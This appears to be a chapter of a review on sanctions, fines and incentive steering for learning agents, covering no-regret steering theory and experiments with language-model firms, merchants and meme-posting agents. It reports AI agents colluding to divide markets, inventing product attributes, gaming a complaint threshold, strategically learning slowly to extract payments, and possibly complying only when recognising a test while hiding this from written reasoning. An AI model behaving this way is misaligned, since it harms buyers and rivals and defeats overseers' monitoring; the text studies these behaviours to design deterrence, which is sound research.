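In the block-pushing game, a teacher that pushes hard a quarter of the time gives the student an average payoff of 2.25 for either action, and it can steer the student toward either one by pushing hard more or less often. In the warehouse, no strategy can do this because keeping tools is always better. For games with two actions each, the theorem in effect identifies the games that Brafman and Tennenholtz solve with one fixed action. This limit does not apply to their Q-learner, because its estimates depend on what happened in the previous round. Zhang, Du and Dong assume that learning is continuous and that the steering player knows the learner's payoffs.

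Other learners limit what anyone can gain by steering them. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers agents that could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. In the long run, a leader facing such an agent gets no more than it would by openly committing to a strategy and letting the agent respond as well as it can. In the warehouse, this limit is only −5.

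A designer who can impose fines can solve the problem by fining an agent in the same meeting as the violation. Suppose a robot is fined 10 each time it keeps a tool. Keeping the tool gains it at most 8, so each violation leaves it at least 2 worse off than complying. If the robot's total regret after a million meetings is at most 1,000, it has violated the norm at most 500 times. Fines still work when detection is imperfect, as long as the average fine per violation clearly exceeds the gain.

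### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

Research on *steering* mostly uses payments instead of fines. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts steering with the economics of contracts. The economics of contracts assumes that agents respond optimally from the start, while steering treats their behaviour as changing with each payment.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider a mediator who wants agents to settle on a particular Nash equilibrium of a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The mediator pays each agent that plays its part a small bonus α, plus another 1 if any other agent deviates. Playing its part therefore always earns an agent at least α more than deviating would. As the agents learn this, the mediator makes the larger payment less and less often, until only the bonus remains.

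A larger bonus α makes the agents learn faster but costs the mediator more in every round. If the agents' regret after T rounds grows like √T, the best compromise is to set α proportional to T^(−1/4). The average payment and the distance from the target then shrink at that same rate, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still has to grow without limit. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that any fixed total budget can fail, because agents can satisfy the no-regret condition and still stay away from the target until the budget is spent.

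This method is cheap only because the target is already an equilibrium. Returning tools in the warehouse is not an equilibrium, so an agent will go back to keeping them when the payments stop. A no-regret learner's behaviour depends on the differences between its payoffs, so a fine of 10 for violation has the same effect on it as a payment of 10 for compliance. The advantage of fines is that the designer imposes fewer of them as agents learn to comply, whereas it would have to keep paying for compliance.

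### Learning what the agents want

The mediator in that work knows the agents' payoffs, but a designer often does not. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that not knowing the payoffs can make steering impossible for a player who can act only through its own moves. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the steering player does, in one of the two games some no-regret learner can keep it from the result it could have achieved with full knowledge. Knowing more about the learning rule makes steering possible in certain cases, for example when the learner has two actions and each update raises its payoff.

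Payments can also reveal how much an agent gains by breaking a norm. However, the designer can't measure what a robot gains by keeping tools just by raising the payment for returning them until it starts to do so. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that this method fails because past payments still affect what a learner does now. If earlier rounds went unusually well for the robot, it may behave arbitrarily for a long time without building up regret.

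Their algorithm instead lowers the payment for whatever the agent has just done and raises the payments for its other actions. Suppose a robot gains 0.4 by keeping its tools. The payments start at 1 for each action, and their averages approach 1.2 for returning the tools and 0.8 for keeping them, which makes the robot indifferent between the two. The designer can then infer the 0.4 from the difference between the averages. This works for any no-regret learner, and the number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest error the designer will accept. The designer can then use what it has learned to steer the agents, and can make permanent payments if the outcome is worth the expense.

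The newest result, in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), holds even when the mediator sees much less. The mediator does not know the agents' payoffs and sees only how each round actually went, even in games with several stages. In a single run, it learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium it can reach by recommending actions to the agents, and steers them there. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from the target and the mediator's loss compared with the best equilibrium both shrink like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

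Yorulmaz and Başar also learn payoffs with fewer observations than Zhang, Chen and colleagues. For two agents with two actions each, the main term in their bound is 32/ε² rounds, compared with 32,768/ε², ignoring constant factors. Both methods rely on signals that tell agents which situation they are in, and both assume that agents have low regret in each situation separately. A warehouse robot that pools all its experience might not meet this condition.

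Designers can also learn from agents' responses outside these models. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), a planner can estimate agents' preferences only from responses that vary smoothly with the incentive. If a fine is so high that nobody breaks the rule, the planner cannot tell how large a fine was needed. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner adjusts incentives more slowly than the agents adapt, so it does not need to know their learning rule. The method's guarantee still requires some prior knowledge of which incentives are safe to use.

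### When the designer misjudges how agents learn

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next behaviour depends only on their current behaviour and the rewards they now face. In the main example, two agents can hunt a stag together for a reward of 5 each or gather food for a smaller reward. An agent that hunts alone gets 0. Both hunting and both gathering are equilibria, and without steering the agents often end up gathering.

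Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for agents with an average learning rate of 0.7 and another for agents with a rate of 1.0. A third strategy inferred the rate from the agents' behaviour. The table shows how often each strategy brought the agents close to the best outcome in 500 steps, and how much it paid.

| | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy for slow learners** | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
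| **Strategy for fast learners** | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| **Strategy that infers the rate** | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

The strategy failed when the designer overestimated the agents' learning rate, but an underestimate only wasted money. A designer who cannot measure how fast agents learn should therefore assume they learn slowly.

Agents may also learn more slowly on purpose. In another experiment with ten agents, some reduced their learning rate when payments were high, which could earn them more payments before they complied. These agents behave exactly like the others until the payments pass a threshold, so small payments do not reveal them. Huang and colleagues trained a strategy to find them by deliberately varying the payments. It identified the agents' types almost perfectly after 30 steps, whereas random variation took more than 300.

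## Testing sanctions on language model agents

An agent that maximises its expected payoff should comply as soon as it learns that the expected sanction exceeds its gain from breaking the rule, before anyone has punished it. It should also react the same way to two messages that describe the same payoffs in different words. Language models may do neither. They may obey an instruction that carries no threat, or ignore a threat until someone tells them what to change. A designer therefore has to find out which part of an enforcement scheme affects them: the rule, the announced penalty, the loss itself or the text that accompanies the loss.

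### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their January 2026 experiment with fines in a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms make the same two products, and a language model runs each firm with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each round, the model sees its own notes and up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, then chooses how much of each product to make. The firms can divide the market even though they cannot message each other.

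A firm that makes one product more cheaply than another will specialise somewhat even under competition, so the experiment compares each run with the game's Nash equilibrium. Suppose a firm's costs are $40 a unit for one product and $50 for the other, its rival's costs are the reverse, and each price falls steadily from $100 as output rises. In equilibrium, each firm makes 1.75 times as much of its cheaper product as of the other. The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and others, in which firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split is 3.2 times as uneven as the equilibrium split, measured by the standard deviation divided by the mean. A ratio above 2.5 counts as severe collusion, the highest level on a scale from 0 to 4.

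Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, each model's prompt banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that its decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds every round, and a firm that crossed them could face escalating sanctions.

| Step | Consequence |
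|---|---|
| **Warning** | A public notice, at no cost |
| **Fine, level 1** | 35% of the round's profit |
| **Fine, level 2** | 75% of the round's profit |
| **Fine, level 3** | 100% of the round's profit |
| **Suspension** | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |

Each fine is at least $200. A firm that returns to acceptable behaviour for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level.

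These fines are large compared with the gain from collusion. With the costs above, firms that divided the market perfectly would each earn about 25 percent more than under competition. The lowest fine cancels this gain if a firm incurs it in more than 56 percent of rounds, and the highest does so at about 20 percent. An agent that responds to expected loss would therefore have a strong reason to compete, as long as the program detected market division that often.

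The experiment covered six model configurations. In three, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, the firms used different models. Each configuration was run 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

| | No restraint | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
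| **Only mild collusion** | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| **Average on the scale from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the average in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect. Severe collusion was 5.6 percentage points lower under the ban, but with 90 runs per regime the true effect could range from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 9. The ban also seemed to affect models differently. With the ban, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

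Every notice warned the firms of financial penalties and suspension, yet the program still had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, it first acted around round 5.

Some of these sanctions may have been false positives that punished ordinary competition. The program acted in nine out of ten runs, but nearly half of the runs showed only mild collusion overall. The sanctions may instead have corrected the firms quickly. Every firm in the experiment was a profit-seeking model, so the results do not show how often the program would have punished a firm that always competed.

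### Fines or notices?

The design does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. In the sanctions regime, each model received a notice every round with its firm's status, its rival's status and, if it had been fined, the rate and the total it had paid. The notice also included advice to diversify across products and avoid lasting market division. The models under the written ban received no such feedback. A firm might therefore have started making both products because the fines made specialising unprofitable, or because the model followed the advice in the notice.

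Two more regimes would help distinguish these explanations. In one, firms would receive the same notices, but the program would never take any money. In the other, the program would take the money and report the deduction without giving advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that, while choosing the parameters, they varied how prominently the notices displayed the fines, but they do not report the results.

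The program also monitored the same features that the experiment used to measure collusion. Two firms could satisfy it by each making equal but small amounts of both products, which would still keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16 percent under sanctions, which suggests that competition increased. However, the fines account for an unknown part of that drop.

Smaller fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which studies firms that choose prices instead of quantities. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters ran two firms, and the same model acted as a "warden" that could fine them. On a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits), the firms scored 0.44 without fines and 0.39 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. With three firms, the score was higher with fines than without.

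But the warden had instructions to fine the firms as little as possible, and its fines took only about 4 percent of the two firms' profits. Without fines, collusion had raised their profits by about 23 percent, so the experiment did not test fines large enough to make competition the better choice.

In the same paper, the effect of a written ban depended heavily on the model. When the DeepSeek firms were told to avoid collusion, they raised prices further and earned less, which looks more like confusion than defiance. Firms run by the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 without a ban and 0.00 with one, even though no sanction backed it. If a designer gave such a model a ban and a fine together, the fine would appear to work even if it had no effect.

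### A marketplace that sees only complaints

The program in the Cournot market has an exact record of what each firm produced. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that cannot check the facts. Language models act as merchants writing product listings. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes. Buyers prefer listings with more attractive attributes, so a merchant can win sales by inventing some, such as calling a product "fully waterproof". *Fabrication* is the share of a merchant's added claims that are not true of the product.

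The simulation knows the truth, but the platform sees only the complaint rate D. If H is the harm that a merchant's false claims cause, p the probability that a misled buyer complains and q the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, then

D = pH + q(1 − H),

plus some random noise. H increases with both the merchant's fabrication and its reputation, because a trusted seller reaches more buyers. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, an honest merchant has a complaint rate of 5 percent, and one with H = 0.4 has a rate of 23 percent.

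The platform gives each merchant a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the merchant sees as a star rating. Reputation recovers a little every round, but complaints lower it by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

A merchant with a lower reputation reaches fewer buyers, so the sanction consists of lost sales. Yang and colleagues call this rule CARP. It has three parameters:

- The *forgiveness band* τ is the complaint rate that the platform ignores. The platform sets it somewhat above the rate of mistaken complaints, which it estimates from the sellers with the fewest complaints. In the main simulation, the mistaken rate is 5 percent and the band extends to about 7.5 percent. The estimate works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group.
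- The slope λ makes the penalty more severe for sellers with a good reputation. Buyers trust these sellers more and are less likely to notice a false claim. If misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about the lowest-rated sellers as about the highest-rated ones, λ should be 4.6 − 1 = 3.6, the value in the simulation.
- The strength c scales the whole penalty. The platform chooses it by weighing deterrence against the risk to honest sellers.

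For example, suppose c = 1 and 10 percent of a merchant's buyers complain, which is 2.5 percentage points above the allowed band. A merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 × 0.025 = 0.115, or more than half a star on a five-star scale. A merchant with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.07.

The slope is the hardest parameter to set in practice. The platform does not know which buyers were misled, so it cannot tell from complaints how much less often misled buyers complain about trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assume a curve, but a real platform would have to audit some listings to estimate it.

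They compared CARP with several other rules. The table shows what share of their sales honest merchants kept under each.

| Rule | Honest merchants' sales |
|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 100% |
| **CARP** | 100% |
| **Average that gives recent complaints more weight** | 96% |
| **Score based on the merchant's whole history** | 96% |
| **Alarm once enough complaints accumulate** | 96% |
| **Flat penalty with c = 3** | 91% |
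| **CARP without the forgiveness band** | 89% |

The forgiveness band protects honest merchants, who lose 11 percent of their sales without it. CARP also did best of all the rules on a combined measure of misled buyers and honest merchants' losses. But the band lets lying merchants cause some harm without penalty, up to 0.025/0.45, or about 0.06, when p = 0.5 and q = 0.05.

### Did the penalty make the merchants honest?

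CARP can protect buyers even if merchants never change their behaviour, because a liar with a poor reputation reaches fewer buyers. That would be closer to incapacitation than to deterrence. To test whether the penalty also changed how merchants behaved, Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with four arms of six rounds each.

| Arm | Penalty | Message to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | No | None |
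| **Placebo** | No | Neutral |
| **Penalty with placebo** | Yes | Neutral |
| **Penalty with reflection** | Yes | Reflection prompt |

The reflection prompt, called SPARC, appears only after a merchant's reputation has fallen. It tells the merchant that its last listing change is hurting it and instructs it to reverse that change. It doesn't mention honesty or specify which claim to remove. In a version with memory, a similar reminder stays in place for the rest of the run. The neutral message is the same length and arrives in the same rounds, but only asks the merchant to review how it organises and words its listings.

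The neutral message changed fabrication by at most 0.04, and adding the penalty to it made almost no further difference. With memory, the penalty and the reflection prompt together cut fabrication by 0.57 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.62 on Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that fabricated most, and by 0.17 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.34 on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without memory, merchants went back to inventing attributes once their reputation had recovered.

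The penalty alone may have failed because the merchants did not understand what had caused it. They were told that sales depended on reputation, but not that false claims would lower it. They had six rounds to discover this, and their rivals' advertising also affected their sales. This arm therefore tests whether a model can learn from an unexplained loss, so a model that fails it might still respond to a threat it understands.

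Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience to the added text. The experiment cannot establish this, because every merchant that received the reflection prompt was also penalized. A model might remove its latest claims because it is told that they are hurting sales, even if sales have not fallen. The penalty would then matter only because it triggers the prompt. A fifth arm could test this by sending the prompt to merchants that face no penalty. If they kept fabricating because they saw that their ratings had not changed, the loss itself would matter.

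### The effect of announcing the penalty

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test that comes closer to deterrence in the strict sense. They told merchants to beat their competitors at all costs and also gave them one of six honesty instructions, ranging from a polite request to a strict prohibition. Without an honesty instruction, between 82 and 99 percent of the added claims were false, depending on the model. The only instruction that made a large difference warned that false claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty.

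With this warning, the fabrication rate was 48 percent on GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent on Gemini-2.5-Flash, but still 81 percent on Gemma and 72 percent on Llama. The first two models apparently responded to a penalty they had not yet experienced. However, the warning also told merchants to list only genuine attributes, so the threat alone may not explain its effect. The warning had little effect on Gemma and Llama, but they responded most to the reflection prompt, perhaps partly because they had more false claims to remove.

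Explaining the rule was also less effective than the reflection prompt when the penalty was real. In another arm, the merchants' instructions stated every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Fabrication stayed near 50 percent, compared with 6 to 31 percent under the reflection prompt.

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasons merchants gave for their changes. With the reflection prompt, merchants under the penalty attributed a loss to their own earlier claim in 62 to 80 percent of their explanations, and cited a rule about honesty in at most 13 percent. But the prompt includes the statement that their last change caused the loss, so they may just be repeating it.

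A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to its behavior. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activations, which moved its firms from almost full competition (0.01) to strong collusion (0.78). Another copy of the model, asked to judge the written reasoning, put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout.

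The evidence therefore suggests that sanctions deterred two of the models to some degree and that all four corrected themselves when prompted. It is unclear whether this self-correction requires a real loss. In practice, a platform cannot add a reflection prompt to a merchant that somebody else owns. It can send a notice explaining which claims lowered the merchant's reputation, but the owner may filter the notice out.

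### Tests on newer models

The four models in the marketplace study came out between December 2024 and mid-2025, and those in the Cournot experiment came out in 2025. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents choose memes to post and earn points when people like their posts. Some memes are harmful, for instance because they mock a disability. The simulation removes 30 percent of harmful posts, and the agents know about this risk.

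A post with a base value of b earns 6b in a suitable community if it stays up, but a harmful post loses 4b if the simulation removes it, which happens 30 percent of the time. A harmful post is therefore worth 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b on average, half as much as a harmless post with the same base value. The models still chose harmful memes in 26 to 79 percent of rounds under ordinary conditions.

Sakib and colleagues then raised the disclosed risk of removal to 50 percent, which lowers the average value of a harmful post from 3b to b. The agents did not choose harmful memes less often. The share of harmful memes went from 30.3 to 36.4 percent in a neutral setting and from 40.4 to 42.6 percent when agents had to reach a target to stay in the simulation, but both changes are within the margin of error.

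The agents did respond somewhat to the risk, however. When Sakib and colleagues lowered it to 20 percent for four models, those models chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often under pressure, but hardly more often without pressure.

The agents seem to have overestimated what harmful memes would earn. Deterrence depends on the gain an agent expects, so a designer who bases a sanction on the true gain can set it too low. In this case, telling agents how little harmful memes earn might help more than removing more of the memes.

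Sakib and colleagues also report that agents chose harmful memes in 63.3 percent of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5 percent after a round without one. They conclude that removal does not deter. But agents that often choose harmful memes also have more posts removed, which would produce such a gap even if no agent reacted to removals. If one agent chose harmful memes 90 percent of the time and another 20 percent, whatever happened to their posts, and 30 percent of harmful memes were removed, then harmful memes would make up 77 percent of choices after a removal and 51 percent after a round without one.

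The simulation randomly removes some harmful posts and leaves others up, so researchers could make a fairer comparison by looking at what agents do after each kind of post.

In a test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, a rule that eliminated agents for missing an earnings target raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent. Threatening language without such a rule had no clear effect. The models responded to the rule by taking risks that lowered their expected earnings.

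*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on running an online trading business in which selling without the required approvals leads to substantial fines. It lists compliance violations among the failings of the weaker models. The difference could reflect stronger models' better planning rather than greater sensitivity to fines, because an agent has to find out which approvals it needs and apply early enough. To measure the response to fines, researchers would have to vary the fine while keeping the model the same.

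### A checklist for testing deterrence

Together, these experiments suggest a sequence of comparisons, each of which changes only one thing.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **No rule or a stated rule** | Obedience to an instruction |
| **A stated rule, with or without an announced penalty** | Deterrence by the threat |
| **An announced penalty that the designer does or does not impose** | The effect of experiencing the penalty |
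| **A real penalty with a neutral message or an explanation** | Prompted self-correction |
| **The same explanation with or without a real loss** | Whether the loss itself matters |

The no-penalty arm should have the same instructions, rivals and market conditions as the others. The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from the period before the first sanction. In the Cournot market, for example, researchers could compare the first few rounds with and without announced fines. They should also count first and repeat violations separately.

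The placebo should match the real message in length and timing, as it does in the marketplace study. Otherwise, if the interruption itself makes the model reconsider its choice, the change could look like an effect of the penalty. A designer should also test several wordings of the threat that describe the same payoffs, since a rational agent would respond equally to all of them.

The population should include agents that always comply. The compliant agents in the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt showed the damage from false reports, and honest merchants showed the losses that most of the reputation rules caused. A simple program can serve as a compliant agent. In the Cournot market, it would produce the equilibrium quantities every round, and any fine it received would be a false positive.

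A test of sanctions should include at least one agent that tries to game the rule. Yang and colleagues told some merchants that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints, without giving the exact figure, and instructed them to stay just below it. A liar that calculated perfectly would mislead about 2 percent of buyers this way. The language models misjudged the limit and fabricated 47 to 77 percent of their added claims. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24 to 35 percent of buyers. A designer who plans only for a rational violator may therefore greatly underestimate the harm.

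The demands of the agents' owners also matter. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes an experiment with two opposing threats. In one condition, selling agents receive a message from the chief executive saying that the company will shut them down if their profit margins are too low. In another, an overseer reads the sellers' messages, and the sellers are warned in their instructions that they will lose their trading licence if they collude. A test that combined the two could show whether the designer's threat still works when an owner makes an opposing one.

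If the penalty reduces violations, the designer can test whether agents respond to its average size, as the theory assumes, by comparing a frequent, moderate fine with a rare, large one that costs violators the same on average. If agents respond to only one of these, the designer cannot rely on the average penalty alone. The test needs many runs because many short simulations will end before a one-in-a-hundred penalty occurs.

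A model may recognise that it is being tested and comply only during the test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which were programmed to pollute less during emissions tests. The paper recommends keeping test scenarios off the public internet, replacing them often, and pairing each model with a variety of competitors. It also suggests examining the model's internal activations for signs that it recognises the test, since its written reasoning may not reveal this. A test result would apply only to the prompt and model version tested, so changing either would require a new test.

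## Revising sanctions while the system runs

A sanction that worked in testing can fail a month later, because makers release new robots and new makers arrive. Suppose the warehouse designer catches half of all violations and sets the fine at 25, which deters any maker that gains less than 12.5. A maker whose next robot gains 15 will still break the rule. If most makers gain only 4, a fine just above 8 would deter them, and a fine of 25 only increases what honest makers lose through false positives.

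The designer usually cannot observe these gains. It also does not know how much risk makers will accept, or how many would return the tools anyway out of regard for others. It can start with a guess and revise it based on the violations it observes.

### Fines that rise and fall with violations

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, simulate this approach for companies whose software agents sign contracts with each other. They consider agents hardwired to punish unrealistic in business, so the institution that hosts the contracts imposes fines, which it can take from deposits. They assume the institution detects every violation at no cost.

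A contract consists of linked obligations, such as paying for goods and then delivering them. Each obligation has its own fine, which starts at 0. After every step of the simulation, the institution raises the fine by 0.1 if violations exceeded a tolerated number and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. The fine therefore settles at a level where violations exceed the tolerated number in about one step out of eleven.

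If the system has N agents and x of them had to decide about the obligation in this step, the tolerated number is

2tN/(1 + e^(−5x/N)) − tN,

where t is 0.1 in the simulation. If all agents face the decision, the institution tolerates violations by about 10 percent of them. If only a few do, it tolerates almost 25 percent of those few. In a population of 1,000, ten violations among ten decisions raise the fine, while ten among a hundred lower it.

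The agents differ in two traits, each between 0 and 1. An agent with risk tolerance R signs a contract only if the highest fine it could face is at most 10R/(1 − R). An agent with social awareness A keeps an obligation as long as breaking it would gain the agent at most 10A/(1 − A). Keeping an obligation costs the agent 10 and gives its partner 12.

Under these formulas, a higher fine makes agents more likely to comply but less willing to sign. At the last obligation in a contract, the agent has nothing more to expect from its partner, so breaking the obligation gains it 10 − F, where F is the fine. An agent with A = 0.25 complies once the fine reaches 6.7, and one with A = 0.1 once it reaches 8.9. If both traits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, keeping violations at the tolerated level takes a fine between 6.7 and 8.9. But a fine of 6.7 makes 40 percent of agents refuse the role that carries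 this obligation, and a fine of 8.9 makes 47 percent refuse it.

In simulations with 10,000 agents and 1,000 steps, the fines stabilised for every combination of contract and decision rule that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira report. Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, adds that in most cases the fines hardly reduced the number of contracts. One reason may be that an agent that refused one role could be offered another in the next step.

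Agents that thought through the whole contract expected their partners to be as selfish as themselves. They expected nothing in return for meeting their first obligation, so they broke it. The institution needed higher fines to deter them, and cautious agents signed fewer contracts. In one type of contract, an agent that broke an obligation had to make up for it. Once the fines for refusing to do so were high enough, the fines for the original violations fell to zero, and those violations had stopped before step 400.

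Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2011), in *Social control in a normative framework*, report that fines end up lower in populations that avoid risk or care about others. These two results have different causes. Agents that care about others comply under less pressure. Risk tolerance affects only whether an agent signs a contract, so cautious agents lower the fine by not signing, since they then have no obligations to break. A low fine therefore does not prove that a population is easy to deter.

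The method failed when most agents were both cautious and selfish, with R and A around 0.1. An agent with R = 0.1 refuses any contract with a fine above 1.1, but one with A = 0.1 needs a fine of 8.9 to comply, so no fine can make an agent with both values sign and comply. Lopes Cardoso found that few agents signed, and those that did broke their obligations.

### Revising sanctions by their results

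This rule assumes that violations are always harmful. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz drop that assumption and judge sanctions by whether the system achieves its goals. They simulate cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The designer wants short trips and few stopped cars.

Drivers differ in how large a sanction they will accept to drive fast or close to the car ahead. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the designer already has a correct estimate of these preferences, which it might have obtained by asking drivers or observing their choices. In a population split equally among their four types of driver, all drivers have a reason to break a norm when the sanction is 0, 50 percent do when it is 1, 25 percent when it is 2, and none when it is 3. The actual violation rate may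 be lower, since a driver who wants to speed may be stuck behind a slow car.

While the system runs, it learns how compliance affects traffic under each traffic condition. It does this with a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. Suppose the goals for the road are met 90 percent of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 50 percent when they do not. If half of them obey, the goals are met 70 percent of the time. To raise this to 82 percent, the designer must reduce violations from 50 to 20 percent. The lowest sanction that guarantees this reduction is 3.

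Dell'Anna and colleagues compare six strategies for choosing the next sanctions. The two *synergy* strategies determine only whether each norm helps more when drivers obey it or break it. The naive version considers how drivers currently treat the other norm, while the combined version searches for the best combination of obeyed and broken norms. The two *sensitivity* strategies also estimate how much the violation rate must change, as in the example above. The naive version does this for one norm at a time, and the joint version for all norms together. The last two strategies also estimate which norms drivers were most likely breaking when the system missed its goals, and one of them, the *state-based* strategy, revises only some of the norms at each step.

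The researchers ran 12 experiments with different populations and norms. Each had 256 possible configurations of sanctions, and between 3 and 96 of them were good enough. The table gives the average number of revisions each strategy needed in four of the experiments. The last row is calculated for a search that tries configurations in random order without repeating any.

| Good configurations out of 256 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 96 |
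|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive synergy** | 20.6 | 33.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| **Combined synergy** | 38.4 | 28.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| **Naive sensitivity** | 52.3 | 36.6 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| **Joint sensitivity** | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| **Synergy plus likely explanation** | 36.0 | 32.5 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| **State-based** | 32.8 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| **Random order** | 63.3 | 50.4 | 35.7 | 1.6 |

In the hardest experiment, 98.8 percent of configurations fail. Dell'Anna and colleagues give this figure as the average share that a random search would explore, but a search without repeats would have to try every failing configuration only in the worst case. Even so, joint sensitivity needed only about a fifth as many revisions as a random search would. When many configurations work, the choice of strategy hardly matters.

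An average of 12 revisions may still be too many for a real road, where each unsuccessful attempt affects drivers. From its worst starting point, joint sensitivity needed 162 revisions. The experiments also assume that drivers' preferences stay the same. If those preferences change, the designer has to give less weight to what it learned before, and an earlier failure is no longer a good reason to rule out a configuration.

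### Starting with a light sanction

Both methods change the sanction for everyone, but a designer can also vary it with each agent's record. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, included *graduated sanctions* among her principles for lasting institutions, with a light penalty for a first violation and heavier ones for repeated violations. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to govern AI agents in companies. The sanctions in the Cournot experiment were also graduated, from a warning with no penalty to suspension.

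Suppose a maker builds a robot that will visit the warehouse four times, and programs it either to always return tools or to always keep them. Keeping them gains 10 per visit, and the designer detects half of the violations. The fine is 10 for the first detected violation, 30 for the second and 60 for each one after that.

| Detected violation | Fine | Probability that it occurs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
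| **First** | 10 | 15/16 | 9.4 |
| **Second** | 30 | 11/16 | 20.6 |
| **Third** | 60 | 5/16 | 18.8 |
| **Fourth** | 60 | 1/16 | 3.8 |

The first fine alone does not deter the maker, because a single violation gains 10 and costs 5 on average. Keeping tools on all four visits gains 40 but costs 52.5, so the maker does better with a robot that complies.

This schedule also costs honest makers less than a flat fine, because a compliant robot rarely gets a second fine. If the designer mistakenly fines a compliant robot on one visit in ten, its maker pays 5.2 on average over the four visits. With the flat fine of just over 25 calculated earlier for this error rate, the maker would pay just over 10 on average.

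However, the schedule deters only a maker that cannot change the program between visits. A maker that can change it will let its robot keep tools until the designer first catches the robot, then make it comply. On average, this gains the maker 18.8 and costs it 9.4. To deter such a maker, the first detection must cost it more than 20 in total, even if the robot never breaks the rule again. The designer could add a period of restricted access that costs the maker more than 10. Near the last visit there is no time left for such a period, so the first fine itself would have to be higher.

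A light sanction may deter more than its size suggests if it shows agents that somebody is watching. Tyler (2024) explains in *Perceptual Deterrence* that being sanctioned changes people's estimates of how likely they are to be sanctioned again. But a violator that escapes detection may conclude that the risk is small.

Starting with light sanctions is a poor choice if a single violation can do serious damage, or if agents can leave or change their names after the first violation. It also works poorly for simple learners, because they would gain from their first violations. Light sanctions are probably a better start for minor violations that are easy to mistake for compliance.

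### Signs that a scheme is failing

Violations may rise after the designer introduces a fine. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks before the fine and twelve weeks with it in place. The number of late parents increased significantly, and it did not fall after the centres abolished the fine.

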